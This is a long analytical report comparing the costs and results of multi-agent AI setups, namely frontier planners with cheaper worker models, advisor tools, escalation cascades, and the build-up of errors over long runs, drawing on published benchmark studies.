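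Abrams got that result by instructing the solo Fable to check every fact against at least two sources. Without that instruction, it read one source per fact and cost less than the mixed team, so a user who needs only one source would pay more for the team. The extra checking did not cover the list of parks, which both the solo Fable and the team took from memory. Both wrongly put Kings Canyon in tenth place instead of Great Smoky Mountains.

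Some teams of models do better because they use more tokens. In an older test by Anthropic, Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 workers beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research questions. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in BrowseComp performance. Spending more on tokens to get a better answer is reasonable, but it is different from getting the same answer for less money.

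All these ratios go out of date when prices change. At the time of Abrams's test, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with cached input at $1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40, with cached input at $0.20. If one agent did the entire invented 100-step run, it would have cost $13.40 on Fable 5 and would cost $4.78 on Fable 5.2, excluding the surcharge for storing text in the cache.

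Sonnet 5's launch price was $2 for input and $10 for output, which also puts its cached input at $0.20. Rereading a long conversation, the fastest-growing part of the bill, therefore now costs the same on either model. Cheaper workers still save money on new input and output, and separate context windows still keep conversations shorter.

### When the frontier model did better alone

*LLM Benchmarks*, from the programming blog AkitaOnRails, describes the test least favorable to mixed teams. Various teams built a small chat application from scratch with the web framework Rails, and each result was scored out of 100. The baseline, Opus 4.7 alone, scored 97 in 18 minutes for about $4.

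In the first round, none of the seven planners started any workers, although they were able to and had strongly worded instructions to do so. In the second round, the planner could not write code, so it had to delegate. The teams that finished scored between 90 and 95. A few of them cost less than $4, but none matched the quality of Opus alone.

In the third round, Opus wrote briefs for a separate program that ran the cheaper model. With Kimi K2.6 as the worker, the application scored 97, the same as with Opus alone. Kimi's usage cost $0.37, but Opus took three to five steps per brief to read the last result, write the next brief and check the files, at 15 to 25 cents a step. AkitaOnRails estimates that these steps added about $5, which made the pair more expensive than Opus alone. The run also took around twice as long. The worker's log, where a user would naturally look for the cost, did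 not include Opus's share.

In one combination, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting directed the same model at medium. The pair scored 94 and cost $1 to $3, compared with about $16 for GPT-5.4 alone.

The evidence is thin. It covers one small application, with one score per team, and the baseline's cost is listed as $1.10 in one table and $4 elsewhere. AkitaOnRails warns that the result might reverse for large batches of independent work, such as applying the same change to 50 files. The parts of a small application depend heavily on one another, so the planner had to read each result before writing the next brief.

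Planning has a cost even without workers. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) measured this cost on short questions in arithmetic, common sense and mathematics. Each model answered directly, then again after the agent framework CrewAI made it write a plan in a fixed format. The same model planned and answered, so the test did not combine different models.

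Two GPT-5.6 models took 2.5 to 4 times as long with the plan as without it, and Claude Opus 5 took 9.2 to 15 times as long, while accuracy barely changed. CrewAI's format caused much of the delay, since Opus 5 took only 2.3 to 2.7 times as long when it wrote its plan in free text. Orogat and colleagues measured time rather than money for these models, but the longer plans also use more tokens. A plan can't save anything when a model can answer the question in one call.

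### When delegation costs more than it saves

Delegation saves money overall when the saving on reading exceeds the cost of the handover. If the worker reads R new tokens instead of the planner, the saving is roughly R × (p_planner − p_worker), where p_planner and p_worker are the two models' input prices per token.

Claude Fast calculates the cost of a handover with a 2,000-token brief and a 2,000-token report, at the July prices of Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. Writing and reading the two texts costs $0.144. Moving 500,000 tokens of reading to Sonnet saves $4, far more than the handover costs, but moving 20,000 tokens saves only $0.16, which is slightly more than the handover costs.

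That calculation leaves out the cost of rereading the planner's own conversation. If a planner on Fable 5 has accumulated 200,000 tokens, each extra step costs $0.20 in cached reading before any output, which is more than the brief and report together. That helps explain the bill in the AkitaOnRails test. A handover saves money only if it spares the planner more steps than it adds for briefing and checking the worker.

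Splitting the work too finely can also use up the saving, because every new worker has to read the background. If Sonnet costs a fifth as much as Fable, six Sonnet workers reading the same document cost more than one Fable planner reading it once, although re-reading it at every later step would add a little to the planner's cost. Abrams found that dividing the park questions into more and narrower briefs raised the bill. Parallel workers can also repeat each other's searches because they don't share results. Reusing a worker that has already read the material avoids some of this cost if its cache has not expired.

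Some work also requires the planner to read the original material. If the planner reads a contract itself because a worker's summary might have missed a clause, the user pays for both readings.

Savings also depend on how a person pays. On a monthly subscription, an extra call to the frontier model costs nothing until the allowance runs out, so delegation helps only people who reach the limit. Willison (2026), for example, had Fable pass programming work to Sonnet and trivial edits to the smaller Haiku. He reports that his Fable allowance shrank more slowly, though he did not measure by how much.

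The cost of failed work is harder to predict. Suppose a task costs $1 on the frontier model, or 20 cents on a worker plus 20 cents for briefing and checking. If the planner redoes every failed task itself, delegation saves money as long as fewer than 60% of tasks fail. That limit is generous, but it assumes the planner catches every failure. If the planner accepts bad work and builds on it, later repairs can cost far more than the 60 cents saved by delegating.

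## Which work can be given to a weaker model without losing quality?

Weaker models can search, read and run tests for a stronger one with little loss of quality, but the evidence on letting them write code is mixed. In Gu and Lin's Delegent tests, even a two-billion-parameter worker was good enough as long as the planner made every code change itself. Cursor instead left all the coding to cheap workers, and the SQLite database they wrote eventually passed its whole test suite.

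### Exploring, coding and testing

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches by changing which stage of a job the planner could delegate. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which sells language models, but the test included none of Cohere's models.

The team used the 200 tasks in ProgramBench. In each task, an agent gets a finished program that it can run but not open, and the program's documentation. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter. Hidden tests score the new program, and scores here are out of 100.

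The main runs used three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models: Sol (the strongest), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). Luna costs a twentieth as much as Sol per input token and about a seventeenth as much per output token. The planner could start up to five workers, and each received only its own brief. Depending on its instructions, the planner used workers for one stage (exploring before any coding, writing code, or testing the result) or for all three. The baseline was a single agent with the same advice to plan, then code, then test.

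Samway and colleagues misleadingly call the exploring workers "planners". These workers run the original program with different inputs and report what it does. The "lead", which this report calls the planner, reconciles the reports, chooses the design, and writes and checks all the code. Their results therefore don't show that a cheap model can plan.

The table gives average scores and costs per task with Sol as the planner. In these runs, Sol could continue working while its workers were busy.

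| What Sol delegated | Score with Sol workers | Cost | Score with Luna workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Sol alone) | 57.7 | $0.38 | 57.7 | $0.38 |
| Exploring | 63.6 | $1.24 | 60.5 | $0.50 |
| Writing code | 59.3 | $0.84 | 56.3 | $0.45 |
| Testing | 59.1 | $1.15 | 58.1 | $0.48 |
| All three | 63.2 | $2.55 | 58.1 | $0.72 |

Teams made up entirely of Sol beat Sol alone, but most of them cost three to seven times as much. Delegating only the exploration worked as well as delegating everything, at half the cost. The hard part of these tasks is finding out what the original program does, and several workers can try different features at once.

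To compare what each dollar buys, Samway and colleagues divide the gain in score by the added cost:

η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo)

When Sol had to wait for its workers, Sol explorers raised the average score by 3.8 points for each extra $100 spent across all 200 tasks, and no other use of Sol workers raised it by more than 2.4. Luna explorers raised it by 51 points per extra $100, while Luna coders lowered it by 12. A small change in price would change the figure of 51 a lot, because Luna explorers added only about two cents to the cost of a task.

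The table gives a steadier comparison. Luna explorers raised the score by 2.8 points for an extra 12 cents, while Sol explorers raised it by 5.9 points for an extra 86 cents. Luna therefore provided 47.5% of the gain for 13.9% of the added cost. With Luna coders, the team scored 1.4 points less than Sol alone and cost more. That loss is small, but it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of either setup, which was at most 1.1 points.

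Switching from Sol to Luna workers lost 3.1 points when they explored, 3.0 when they coded and 1.0 when they tested. Samway and colleagues conclude that cheap models are worth using for exploration but not for coding, though the table suggests a narrower claim. Luna coders fell below the solo score mainly because delegating the code gained only 1.6 points even with Sol coders.

If that reading is right, cheap coding models could still be worth using on tasks where delegating the coding brings larger gains. Samway and colleagues found larger gains on Commit0-Lite, where an agent rebuilds Python libraries. Each task comes with the file layout, empty functions to fill in and the unit tests, so the agent has little to discover, and many functions can be written separately. Coding was the most effective single stage to delegate in eight of ten settings. This is weak evidence, though, because the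 benchmark has only 16 tasks and Sol already gets a perfect score on 12 of them.

### How far more cheap explorers can go

Samway and colleagues also fixed the team size, pairing Sol with 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers. Adding explorers kept helping up to 16, which scored 2.2 points higher than 2. Together, the 16 explorers ran the original program 109 times and returned 75,000 characters of reports, compared with 15 runs and 17,000 characters for 2 explorers. Adding coders or testers stopped helping after 4.

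The paper's headline result is that sixteen Luna explorers came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. That all-Sol team delegated all three stages and cost $2.55 a task. Another all-Sol team, which delegated only exploration, scored slightly higher and cost $1.24 a task. Compared with that team, the sixteen Luna explorers scored about 1.8 points lower and cost about 38% less, which is still a good saving but a much smaller one. Each fixed-size team also ran only once.

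With the same cheap workers, the team scored lower when its planner was weaker. Using Luna explorers as workers, it scored 42.5 with Luna as the planner, 51.6 with Terra and 60.5 with Sol. The team with a Terra planner and Luna workers cost about half as much as Sol alone but scored 10.3% lower.

A user can also get a good part of the gain without any workers. Telling Sol to plan, code and then test raised its solo score from 52.1 to 57.7, for 14 cents more per task. One team of Sol workers, whose planner had only minimal instructions and did not have to wait for them, scored 55.9 at $0.91, more than twice as much as the single agent cost with better instructions.

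That team did badly because its planner often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did. With the same minimal instructions, a planner that had to wait for its workers scored 61.8. The gap disappeared once the instructions required the planner to collect every report. Waiting lengthened the average run from 2.6 minutes to 6.5.

Letting agents message each other did not help. All-Sol teams scored about the same with messages as without, while all-Luna teams lost between 4.4 and 7.1 points. About half of the Luna workers' attempts to send a message failed, usually because they used the wrong argument name or addressed an agent that did not exist. In Sol teams that delegated every stage, 84% of messages went to the planner, which would have received the workers' reports anyway. Weak workers seem to do better when they just receive a brief and return a report.

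Among the other planners, Claude Opus 4.7 rarely started any workers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much cheaper model, started them readily, but its teams scored no better than Haiku alone and cost roughly twice as much.

The main limitation of these results for long unattended work is that the runs were short, with Sol's teams averaging less than ten minutes per task. A programmer would need far longer to complete a ProgramBench task, but in a run this short an early mistake has little time to affect later work.

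### When the worker limits the result

The Cohere results come from one kind of task, but in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research tested whether the planner or the worker matters more in five fields. Their planner writes a plan but does not supervise the worker carrying it out.

Their method takes a weak and a strong model and runs all four combinations of planner and worker. Let a_SW be the accuracy with a strong planner and a weak worker, and name the other combinations in the same way. The value of upgrading the planner is the average of what the upgrade adds with each worker:

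φ_planner = ½(a_SW − a_WW) + ½(a_SS − a_WS)

The value of upgrading the worker swaps the roles:

φ_worker = ½(a_WS − a_WW) + ½(a_SS − a_SW)

On questions about company accounts, the weak model was Qwen3.5-4B and the strong one was Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy was 28.7% with the weak model in both roles and 57.3% with the strong model in both. A strong planner with a weak worker got 20.0%, while a weak planner with a strong worker got 60.0%. On average, upgrading the planner lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, and upgrading the worker raised it by 34.3 points.

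The result was the opposite for questions about patient records, where upgrading the planner added 29 points and upgrading the worker added 3. Jiang and colleagues explain that these questions mostly depend on choosing the right request to the records system, which the planner does. Questions about accounts require a long search through documents, which the worker does.

Luna's explorers succeeded at a task that also required a lot of searching, but Sol read their reports and could test a doubtful claim by running the program itself. In the accounts test, the planner had finished before the worker started, so it could not correct anything the worker misread. A weak model is safer when a stronger one uses its findings than when its output is the final answer.

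The worker also has to meet some minimum standard. On olympiad mathematics, replacing the 4-billion-parameter worker with the 27-billion-parameter one raised the score by 28.1 points. With Claude Opus 4.6 as planner, the larger worker got 80.6% of the answers right at a twelfth of the cost of using Opus in both roles. A user who had tried only the smallest worker might have concluded that mathematics shouldn't be delegated.

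In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro planned each turn in a timed version of the board game Risk, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash made the moves. This pair won eight of 15 games, while Pro alone won four and Flash alone won three. The estimated cost was $2.80 for the pair, $6.28 for Pro and $2.08 for Flash. If all three were equally good, the pair would still win eight or more games about 9% of the time. The results suggest that Flash could make the moves without weakening play, but they are weak evidence that the pair was better.

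Ekne then had Flash make the moves for four planners. Claude Opus 4.7 won ten of 32 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 won eight each, and Kimi K2.6 won six, which is close to an even split. In an earlier contest, where each model both planned and played, Gemini had won 20 of 32. OpenAI's entry was then the older GPT-5.1, so the comparison is not exact. Still, most of Gemini's earlier advantage seems to have come from carrying out its turns well within the 90-second limit, which a better plan from another model could not provide.

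### When a better planner adds little

Programming tasks take longer and give the planner more chances to intervene. In *LoopArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Alibaba, kept Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus as the worker and changed only the planner. The planner had no access to the code. Each time the worker stopped, another copy of Qwen3.7-Plus summarised the state of the job, and the planner used that summary to choose the next assignment or end the run.

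The test covered 80 full programming tasks, each run three times with each planner. Without a planner, the worker completed 27.5% of them. When the harness simply repeated the original goal each time the worker stopped, the worker completed 31.25%. With the six planners, completion rates ranged from 24.2% (GLM 5.2) to 36.3% (GPT-5.5).

Paying for a stronger planner did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 33.75% of the runs at an estimated $20.63 each. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, completed the same share at $11.58. These estimates leave out caching discounts, and Alibaba also makes the smaller planner. With only 80 tasks, differences of a few points between planners could be due to chance.

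The differences were probably small partly because the planner could see only what the worker's model had put in the summary. The decisions were also hard for planners. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues ran four possible next assignments to see which turned out best, then had planners choose among them. The planners picked the best one 43% to 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

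A strong planner may not be worth its price if it can only prompt a mediocre worker and read summaries of the results. In the Cohere tests, the planner had much more influence on the outcome because it could run the original program and write the code itself.

### Why cheap coders worked for Cursor

Cohere's and Cursor's findings conflict partly because they measured different things. Samway and colleagues found that cheap coders scored slightly below a solo frontier model. Cursor showed that a team with its own Composer 2.5 as the coder could finish a large program, but did not carefully compare the team with a single frontier agent.

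Other researchers have succeeded with cheap coders, though, so the disagreement isn't only about measurement. On a set of software repairs, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 planning for the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points above a mix of the two single-model teams with the same total cost. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8.1 points below that baseline. A different pair, Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1, scored 36 points below it. Because results vary so much with the choice of models and their roles, one pair's success is weak evidence that another pair will succeed.

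In a larger and more useful test, *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), independent researcher Liu had Claude Sonnet 4.6 direct GPT-5-mini on 200 repairs to Python software from SWE-bench Lite. Sonnet had no access to the code, and GPT-5-mini made every edit. The pair solved 62% of the tasks, compared with 60% for Sonnet alone and 51% for GPT-5-mini alone. Liu chose the final instructions partly by testing them on 50 of the 200 tasks, which could have favoured the pair. But the pair also did about as well as Sonnet alone on the other 150 tasks, solving 92 to Sonnet's 91.

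Luna's coding may have failed partly because Luna was too far behind its planner, but that gap can't explain the Cohere results by itself. Working alone with the same instructions, Luna scored 37.4 on ProgramBench and Sol scored 57.7. GPT-5-mini was closer to Sonnet on Liu's tasks, and Composer 2.5 may be closer to Cursor's planners too. If a wide gap were the main problem, the team with Luna as both planner and coder should have suffered least. But that team scored two to three points below Luna alone, while Luna coders working under Terra raised the score by about 1.1 points.

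More detailed briefs better explain Liu's result. Sonnet first sent workers to investigate the code for up to three rounds, then wrote a plan with the cause of the fault, the files to change and what to leave alone. Ideally, it also gave the exact text to find and replace. GPT-5-mini made the edits, but Sonnet had already done much of the difficult reasoning.

Liu also tested a simpler arrangement, in which GPT-5-mini worked freely and Sonnet only reviewed the changes and asked for corrections. That solved 53% of tasks, two points more than GPT-5-mini alone. Adding investigation and a written plan raised the result by another nine points. Detailed briefs help little if the planner fills them with mistakes. When GPT-5-mini was also the planner, the full procedure solved 42% of a 50-task subset, compared with 44% without a planner.

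A detailed brief can also be too strict. The pair solved 52% of the same 50 tasks when the worker always had to follow the plan exactly, 54% when it could always use its own judgment, and 64% when it could use its own judgment on the first attempt but received strict corrections afterwards. The first attempt often revealed something about the code that Sonnet's plan had missed. Liu warns that identical runs on small sets can differ by ten points, so the advantage of the combined approach is uncertain.

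Samway and colleagues also told their planner to write thorough briefs for its coders, covering the required behaviour, the files each coder owned, and the tests to run. It could not give exact edits as Sonnet did, because the program did not exist yet. The coders also had less information about the original than the explorers had, since each coder ran it about once and each explorer about seven times. As the number of coders grew from two to sixteen, the average brief shrank from 1,400 characters to 400, and Luna's share of the edits rose from 54% to 85%. The score fell 1.5 points between four coders and sixteen, which could be chance. If the fall is real, the shorter briefs and Luna's larger share of the code are equally plausible causes.

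Checking is harder to judge. Liu's review-only arrangement suggests that checking adds little when the reviewer only reads the changes, but running tests could catch more. In the Cohere runs, Sol ran the original program only five or six times after the last report, whether it was combining the work of two coders or sixteen, so it probably missed some mistakes. Nobody has repeated those runs with more testing.

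The quality of the checker also matters. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 reviewed a plan by GLM-5.1 before MiniMax carried it out, and the three models got 83.8% of the tasks right. When GPT-5.4 planned and GLM-5.1 reviewed, they got 75.3%, less than when GPT-5.4 planned without a reviewer. When a planner checks a weaker coder's work, the more capable model is at least the one doing the checking.

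The last explanation is that Cursor's workers had time to fix their mistakes. Cursor's runs lasted four hours or more, while the Sol teams with Luna coders averaged about three and a half minutes, and Sol almost never gave a coder a second assignment. In Wang and colleagues' tests, repeating the goal without giving advice raised success from 27.5% to 31.25%, which suggests that extra attempts help somewhat. It also raised the estimated cost from $2.61 to $9.47 a run.

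When Samway and colleagues let Sol delegate all three stages, it gave 38% to 49% of assignments to existing workers. With Luna workers, those teams still scored about the same as Sol alone. Many of the repeat assignments were probably new jobs rather than repairs, and the runs lasted only four to six minutes, so they do not show what Luna could have achieved with several hours and repeated test failures to work through.

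The gap between models therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Liu's tests suggest that good briefs matter more than reviewing work by reading it. The evidence doesn't separate the effects of testing from those of time, because Cursor's long runs had many chances to find and repair faults, while the Cohere coders had few.

The tests also differed in how much the agents had to work out for themselves. This may matter as much as the other differences, though the tests did not isolate it. Cursor's agents had the SQLite manual to work from, Liu's worker was repairing existing code, and Commit0 provides the structure and tests in advance. ProgramBench provides documentation too, but the agents must discover much of the program's behaviour by running it. Cheap coders may do well when someone has already worked out exactly what the code should do, but badly when they have to discover it while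 writing. Researchers could test this by giving Luna coders a complete specification, a test suite and several hours, then taking away one of these at a time.

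## Would it be better to let the cheaper model lead and ask for help?

When an expensive frontier model leads a team, it writes briefs and reads reports even if every step is routine. The advisor arrangement avoids most of that cost by putting the cheaper model in charge and letting it consult a stronger one. For this to work, the cheaper model has to detect when a step is too hard for it, and the evidence so far suggests that it often doesn't.

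### How a consultation works

In the version that Anthropic sells, the cheaper model runs the conversation and calls a tool to get advice, without writing a question. The advisor receives the whole conversation, including every tool result and whatever the cheaper model has written so far in the current turn. Anthropic's servers then discard the advisor's reasoning and return only its advice, which is usually 400 to 700 tokens long.

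Developers can read the advice when Opus 4.8 is the advisor, but Anthropic encrypts it when the advisor is Opus 5.5. Someone investigating a failed overnight run that used Opus 5.5 would see that the cheaper model had called the advisor, but not what advice it received.

The advisor reads the whole conversation each time it is called. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* explains that Claude Code never caches what the advisor reads. Developers who use the tool directly can turn caching on, which saves money from about the third call. Without caching, at Fable 5.2's prices, reading a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs 80 cents, while 1,800 tokens of reasoning and advice cost about 7 cents. A consultation therefore costs little in the first few minutes of a job and much more after several hours.

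### What an advisor adds

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor comes within 10% of Fable's own score on SWE-bench Pro, at 63% of the price. The Decoder reports that the pair reaches about 92% of Fable's performance and that Sonnet consulted Fable roughly once per task.

Sonnet reaches most of that 92% without the advisor. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, which relays Anthropic's numbers, Sonnet 5 alone passed more than 75% of the 482 tasks at 75 cents each. Fable can't have scored above 100%, so Sonnet alone reached at least 75% of Fable's score, and the advisor added at most 17 percentage points. Someone who already uses Sonnet needs to know how much the advisor adds to the 75-cent cost, which the comparison with Fable doesn't show.

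In its first tests, in April, Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.6 working alone with Sonnet 4.6 advised by Opus 4.6. On programming tasks in nine languages, the pair scored 2.7 points higher and cost 11.9% less. An advisor can lower the total cost if a good early plan saves many later steps. But Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, so some of the saving may have come from turning that off.

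The much weaker Haiku 4.5 gained far more from Opus's advice, with its BrowseComp score rising from 19.7% to 41.2%. It still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less. Anthropic sells all of these models and ran the tests itself.

### Knowing when to ask

Cognition had already tried this arrangement under the name Smart Friend. Its own fast, cheap model, SWE-1.5, led the work and could consult Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yan reports that this closed only a small part of the gap between the two models, because SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when to ask and what to ask. Its successor, SWE-1.6, does better but still falls short of what Cognition wants.

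Smart Friend worked well in production when both models were strong, with Claude and GPT models consulting each other. The lead model then mostly chose whichever model was better at the task, such as debugging or writing tests. Choosing this way is probably easier than detecting a mistake in its own reasoning. Yan gives no measurements for either version.

Cognition sends the advisor a copy of the lead model's full context, because a selection could leave out the fact that mattered. Broad questions such as "what should I do?" worked better than specific ones. This is the opposite of the lesson from the ABS briefs, where Claude Opus 5.5 asked its worker narrow questions, but in both cases the stronger model decides what is important. Yan also wants the advisor to raise problems that nobody asked about. If the lead model never opened an important file, the advisor should tell it to read the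 file and ask again, because by default advisors tend to invent theories about what they haven't seen.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of consultations matters. The team at ETH Zurich used Gemini 3 Flash at a low reasoning setting to do the work and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a high setting to advise. Consultations could happen before each new instruction, when progress stalled, and before the system delivered its result. The table compares ways of choosing among those moments on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs. Each task allowed up to four consultations unless the table gives a different limit.

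| When the system consulted Pro | Tasks solved | Consultations per task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (Flash alone) | 18.0% | 0 | $11.48 |
| When the system's own orchestrator chose to | 29.3% | 0.41 | $15.77 |
| At random moments | 28.0% | 2.53 | $17.33 |
| By fixed rules (start, end, stalls) | 41.3% | 2.75 | $21.50 |
| When a trained controller chose to | 48.0% | 2.78 | $22.09 |
| At every opportunity, up to ten | 54.7% | nearly twice the controller's | $27.81 |
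| Not applicable (Pro did all the work) | 62.0% | 0 | $45.90 |

When the system controlled when to request advice, its main problem was requesting it too rarely. It did so on at most 41% of tasks, and 77% of its requests came in the last third of the run. The requests it did make seem to have been fairly well timed, since 0.41 consultations per task helped about as much as 2.53 at random moments.

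The trained controller, called ARIA, takes the decision away from the language models. It considers only how far the job has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the system has already received advice. These give 24 combinations, and ARIA learns from 50 practice tasks whether a consultation is worthwhile in each. A practice run earns

G = Y − κ·N

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations, and κ is a fixed charge for each one. With a charge five times as high, ARIA consulted Pro 1.55 times per task and solved 29.3%.

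ARIA's lead over the fixed rules is ten runs out of 150, which could be chance. In Sowietzki and colleagues' own results, the amount of advice matters a good deal, although they conclude that timing matters more. Consulting at every opportunity, up to ten times, solved more tasks than ARIA did and cost about a quarter more. The best timing also depends on the work. More than half of ARIA's consultations on programming tasks came just before delivery, while 82% of those in telecom customer service came mid-job.

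Even with better timing, 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on the programming tasks happened mainly because Flash received relevant advice and didn't act on it. This was never the main cause when the system decided for itself when to ask, but it asked so rarely that it had little advice to ignore.

Fixed rules for when to consult seem a sensible default, though users of Anthropic's tool may only be able to put them in the prompt. Claude Code has no setting that forces a consultation, and several of Anthropic's newest models, including Sonnet 5.5, reject forced calls. The prompt's wording needs testing. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder to consult raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points but made no difference to Sonnet's. Where models normally waited until their seventh turn or later to consult, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because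 the advisor had little to read. Telling Haiku to consult before its first edit raised its score by about 7.5 points on coding but lowered it by about 4 on questions that required browsing.

### Handing the work over

Handing the work to the stronger model avoids the risk that the cheaper one won't follow its advice. In Google's Antigravity Orchestrator, introduced in November 2026, the cheaper model, Hydrogen, returns control to the planner, Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon, when it gets stuck. According to Xataka, Google claims that Orchestrator comes close to Carbon's success rate on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, while using 24% less of the user's quota and finishing 19% faster. Even a small drop in success could cancel out those savings if somebody has to redo the failed tasks.

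Because the stronger model plans first, Hydrogen doesn't have to judge at the outset whether the job is too hard for it, but it still has to detect trouble later. A recurring error message is easy to detect, but a model that wrongly treats its work as finished has no obvious reason to hand it back. When Flash worked alone on the programming tasks in the ETH Zurich tests, 86% of its failures were mainly failures to check the work properly. Hydrogen might never hand back a task that failed this way.

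Each handover may also be expensive. Martin (2026) explains in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that a prompt cache at Anthropic works with only one model. If Google's caches have the same limit, Carbon has to read the entire conversation at full price whenever it takes over.

A harness can also escalate a task after a failed attempt, without relying on the cheaper model's judgment. Together AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 vs Claude Fable 5 on DeepSWE* (2026) describes a cascade in which DeepSeek V4 Pro tries each programming task first and Fable 5 then tries the ones it failed. The cascade solved 82.7% of tasks at $8.28 each, while Fable alone solved 69.7% at $21.63.

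Those figures depend on knowing exactly which attempts failed. V4 Pro's first attempts cost 24 cents each, and 37.2% of them failed. Adding 37.2% of Fable's $21.63 to the 24 cents gives $8.29, almost exactly the reported cost, so the cascade must have sent Fable every failure and nothing else. Outside a benchmark, few users have a test that accurate. The cascade also gets a second attempt at every task V4 Pro fails. When V4 Pro made two attempts by itself, it solved 78.5% of tasks at least once, for about 48 cents a task.

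Escalation works much worse when the small model has to grade its own answers. Sowietzki and colleagues tested AutoMix, a cascade that works this way, with Flash and Pro. It solved 52% of the programming tasks, fewer than Pro solved alone, and cost $59.68, about 30% more than Pro alone.

### A small model trained to direct larger ones

NVIDIA trained a small model, Orchestrator-8B, to call stronger models routinely, not just when it is stuck. It started as Qwen3-8B, the same model that Ruan and colleagues trained as a planner. At each step it can use a tool or pass a question to a specialised or frontier model. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes the training, which used reinforcement learning to reward good results, efficiency and choices that matched the user's preferences.

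NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* suggests that the training mattered more than model size. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1%. Qwen3-8B, which lacked that training, scored 30.6% with the same models and tools, and its average cost across NVIDIA's tests was three times as high. GPT-5 scored 35.1% with only basic tools, at more than three times Orchestrator-8B's cost. When GPT-5 could also call other models, its score fell to 21.2%.

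NVIDIA tested its own system against models from 2025, and answering exam questions is very different from a job that lasts for hours. Even after training, the small planner from Ruan and colleagues did worse on GAIA than Gemini 3 Flash in the same role. But NVIDIA's comparison with the untrained Qwen3-8B supports Yan's view that models can learn when to call for help.

### Which model should lead

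The two arrangements tend to fail in different places. When a frontier model leads, many mistakes happen at the handovers, because a brief is based on a wrong guess or a report leaves something out. In the broadband example, the planner had never seen the contract, so it could not tell that a worker had missed a clause. A cheaper model doing the work itself would have both contracts in its context window, and an advisor consulted before the final answer could read the clause too. But if the cheaper model had missed the clause, it would have no obvious reason to consult the advisor.

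An advisor is therefore most useful when the parts of a job depend closely on one another and a few decisions determine the result, as in a large code refactor or the search for a recurring bug. A frontier planner is better when a job requires a lot of reading and splits into separate pieces, as BrowseComp questions do. On that benchmark, Fable with Sonnet workers reached 96% of Fable's solo performance at 46% of the cost. Anthropic's figures for Fable advising Sonnet come from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, so the BrowseComp result doesn't show that planning beats advising.

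Long unattended runs favour using the frontier model as the planner. In the advisor arrangement, the whole job builds up in one conversation. If that conversation outgrows the advisor's context window, the call to the advisor returns an error and the cheaper model continues without advice. Compaction can prevent this by replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, but then the advisor also has to rely on that summary. Claude Code users can combine the two arrangements because subagents inherit the advisor setting, so a cheaper worker under a frontier planner can still call the advisor.

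The stronger model is worth testing alone at a lower effort setting, which makes it reason and check less, before building either kind of team. Anthropic recommends starting there, and Martin writes that it can cost less than running a weaker model at high effort. His example compares two versions of Fable, though, so it doesn't show that the same is true of a strong model and a weak one. Low effort can also greatly reduce performance on difficult work. On the 50 hardest tasks of the FrontierCode programming benchmark, Fable 5 scored 30.9% at $19.00 per task with maximum effort and 11.5% at $5.35 per task with low effort.

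## Why do errors build up over a long run, and how far can checking stop them?

A longer run contains more pieces of work that can go wrong, whichever model leads the team. Even a worker that gets 98% of its briefs right will make about four mistakes over 200 briefs, and somebody has to find them.

### The arithmetic of a long run

Suppose a job has n pieces and a worker gets each one wrong with probability e. The planner catches and repairs a share d of the wrong pieces. A piece then stays wrong only if the worker makes a mistake and the check misses it, which happens with probability e(1 − d). If the pieces are independent, the chance that all n end up right is

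P(clean run) = (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

With 200 pieces and an error rate of 2%, the formula gives these results:

| Checking | Errors caught and repaired | Errors left on average | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4 | 2% |
| One check | 90% | 0.4 | 67% |
| A second check that catches half of what the first missed | 95% | 0.2 | 82% |
| A second, independent check as good as the first | 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

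When errors are rare, the chance of a clean run is close to exp(−n·e·(1 − d)), where n is the number of pieces, e is the worker's error rate and d is the share of errors the check catches. The chance therefore depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors left after checking. To keep the same chance over a run ten times as long, the check can miss only a tenth as large a share of errors. With 2,000 pieces, for example, catching 90% of errors gives the same 2% chance as 200 pieces with no check. If a cheaper worker has an error rate of 4% instead of 2%, the chance over 200 pieces with a 90% check falls from 67% to 45%, and the check has to catch 95% of errors to bring it back to 67%.

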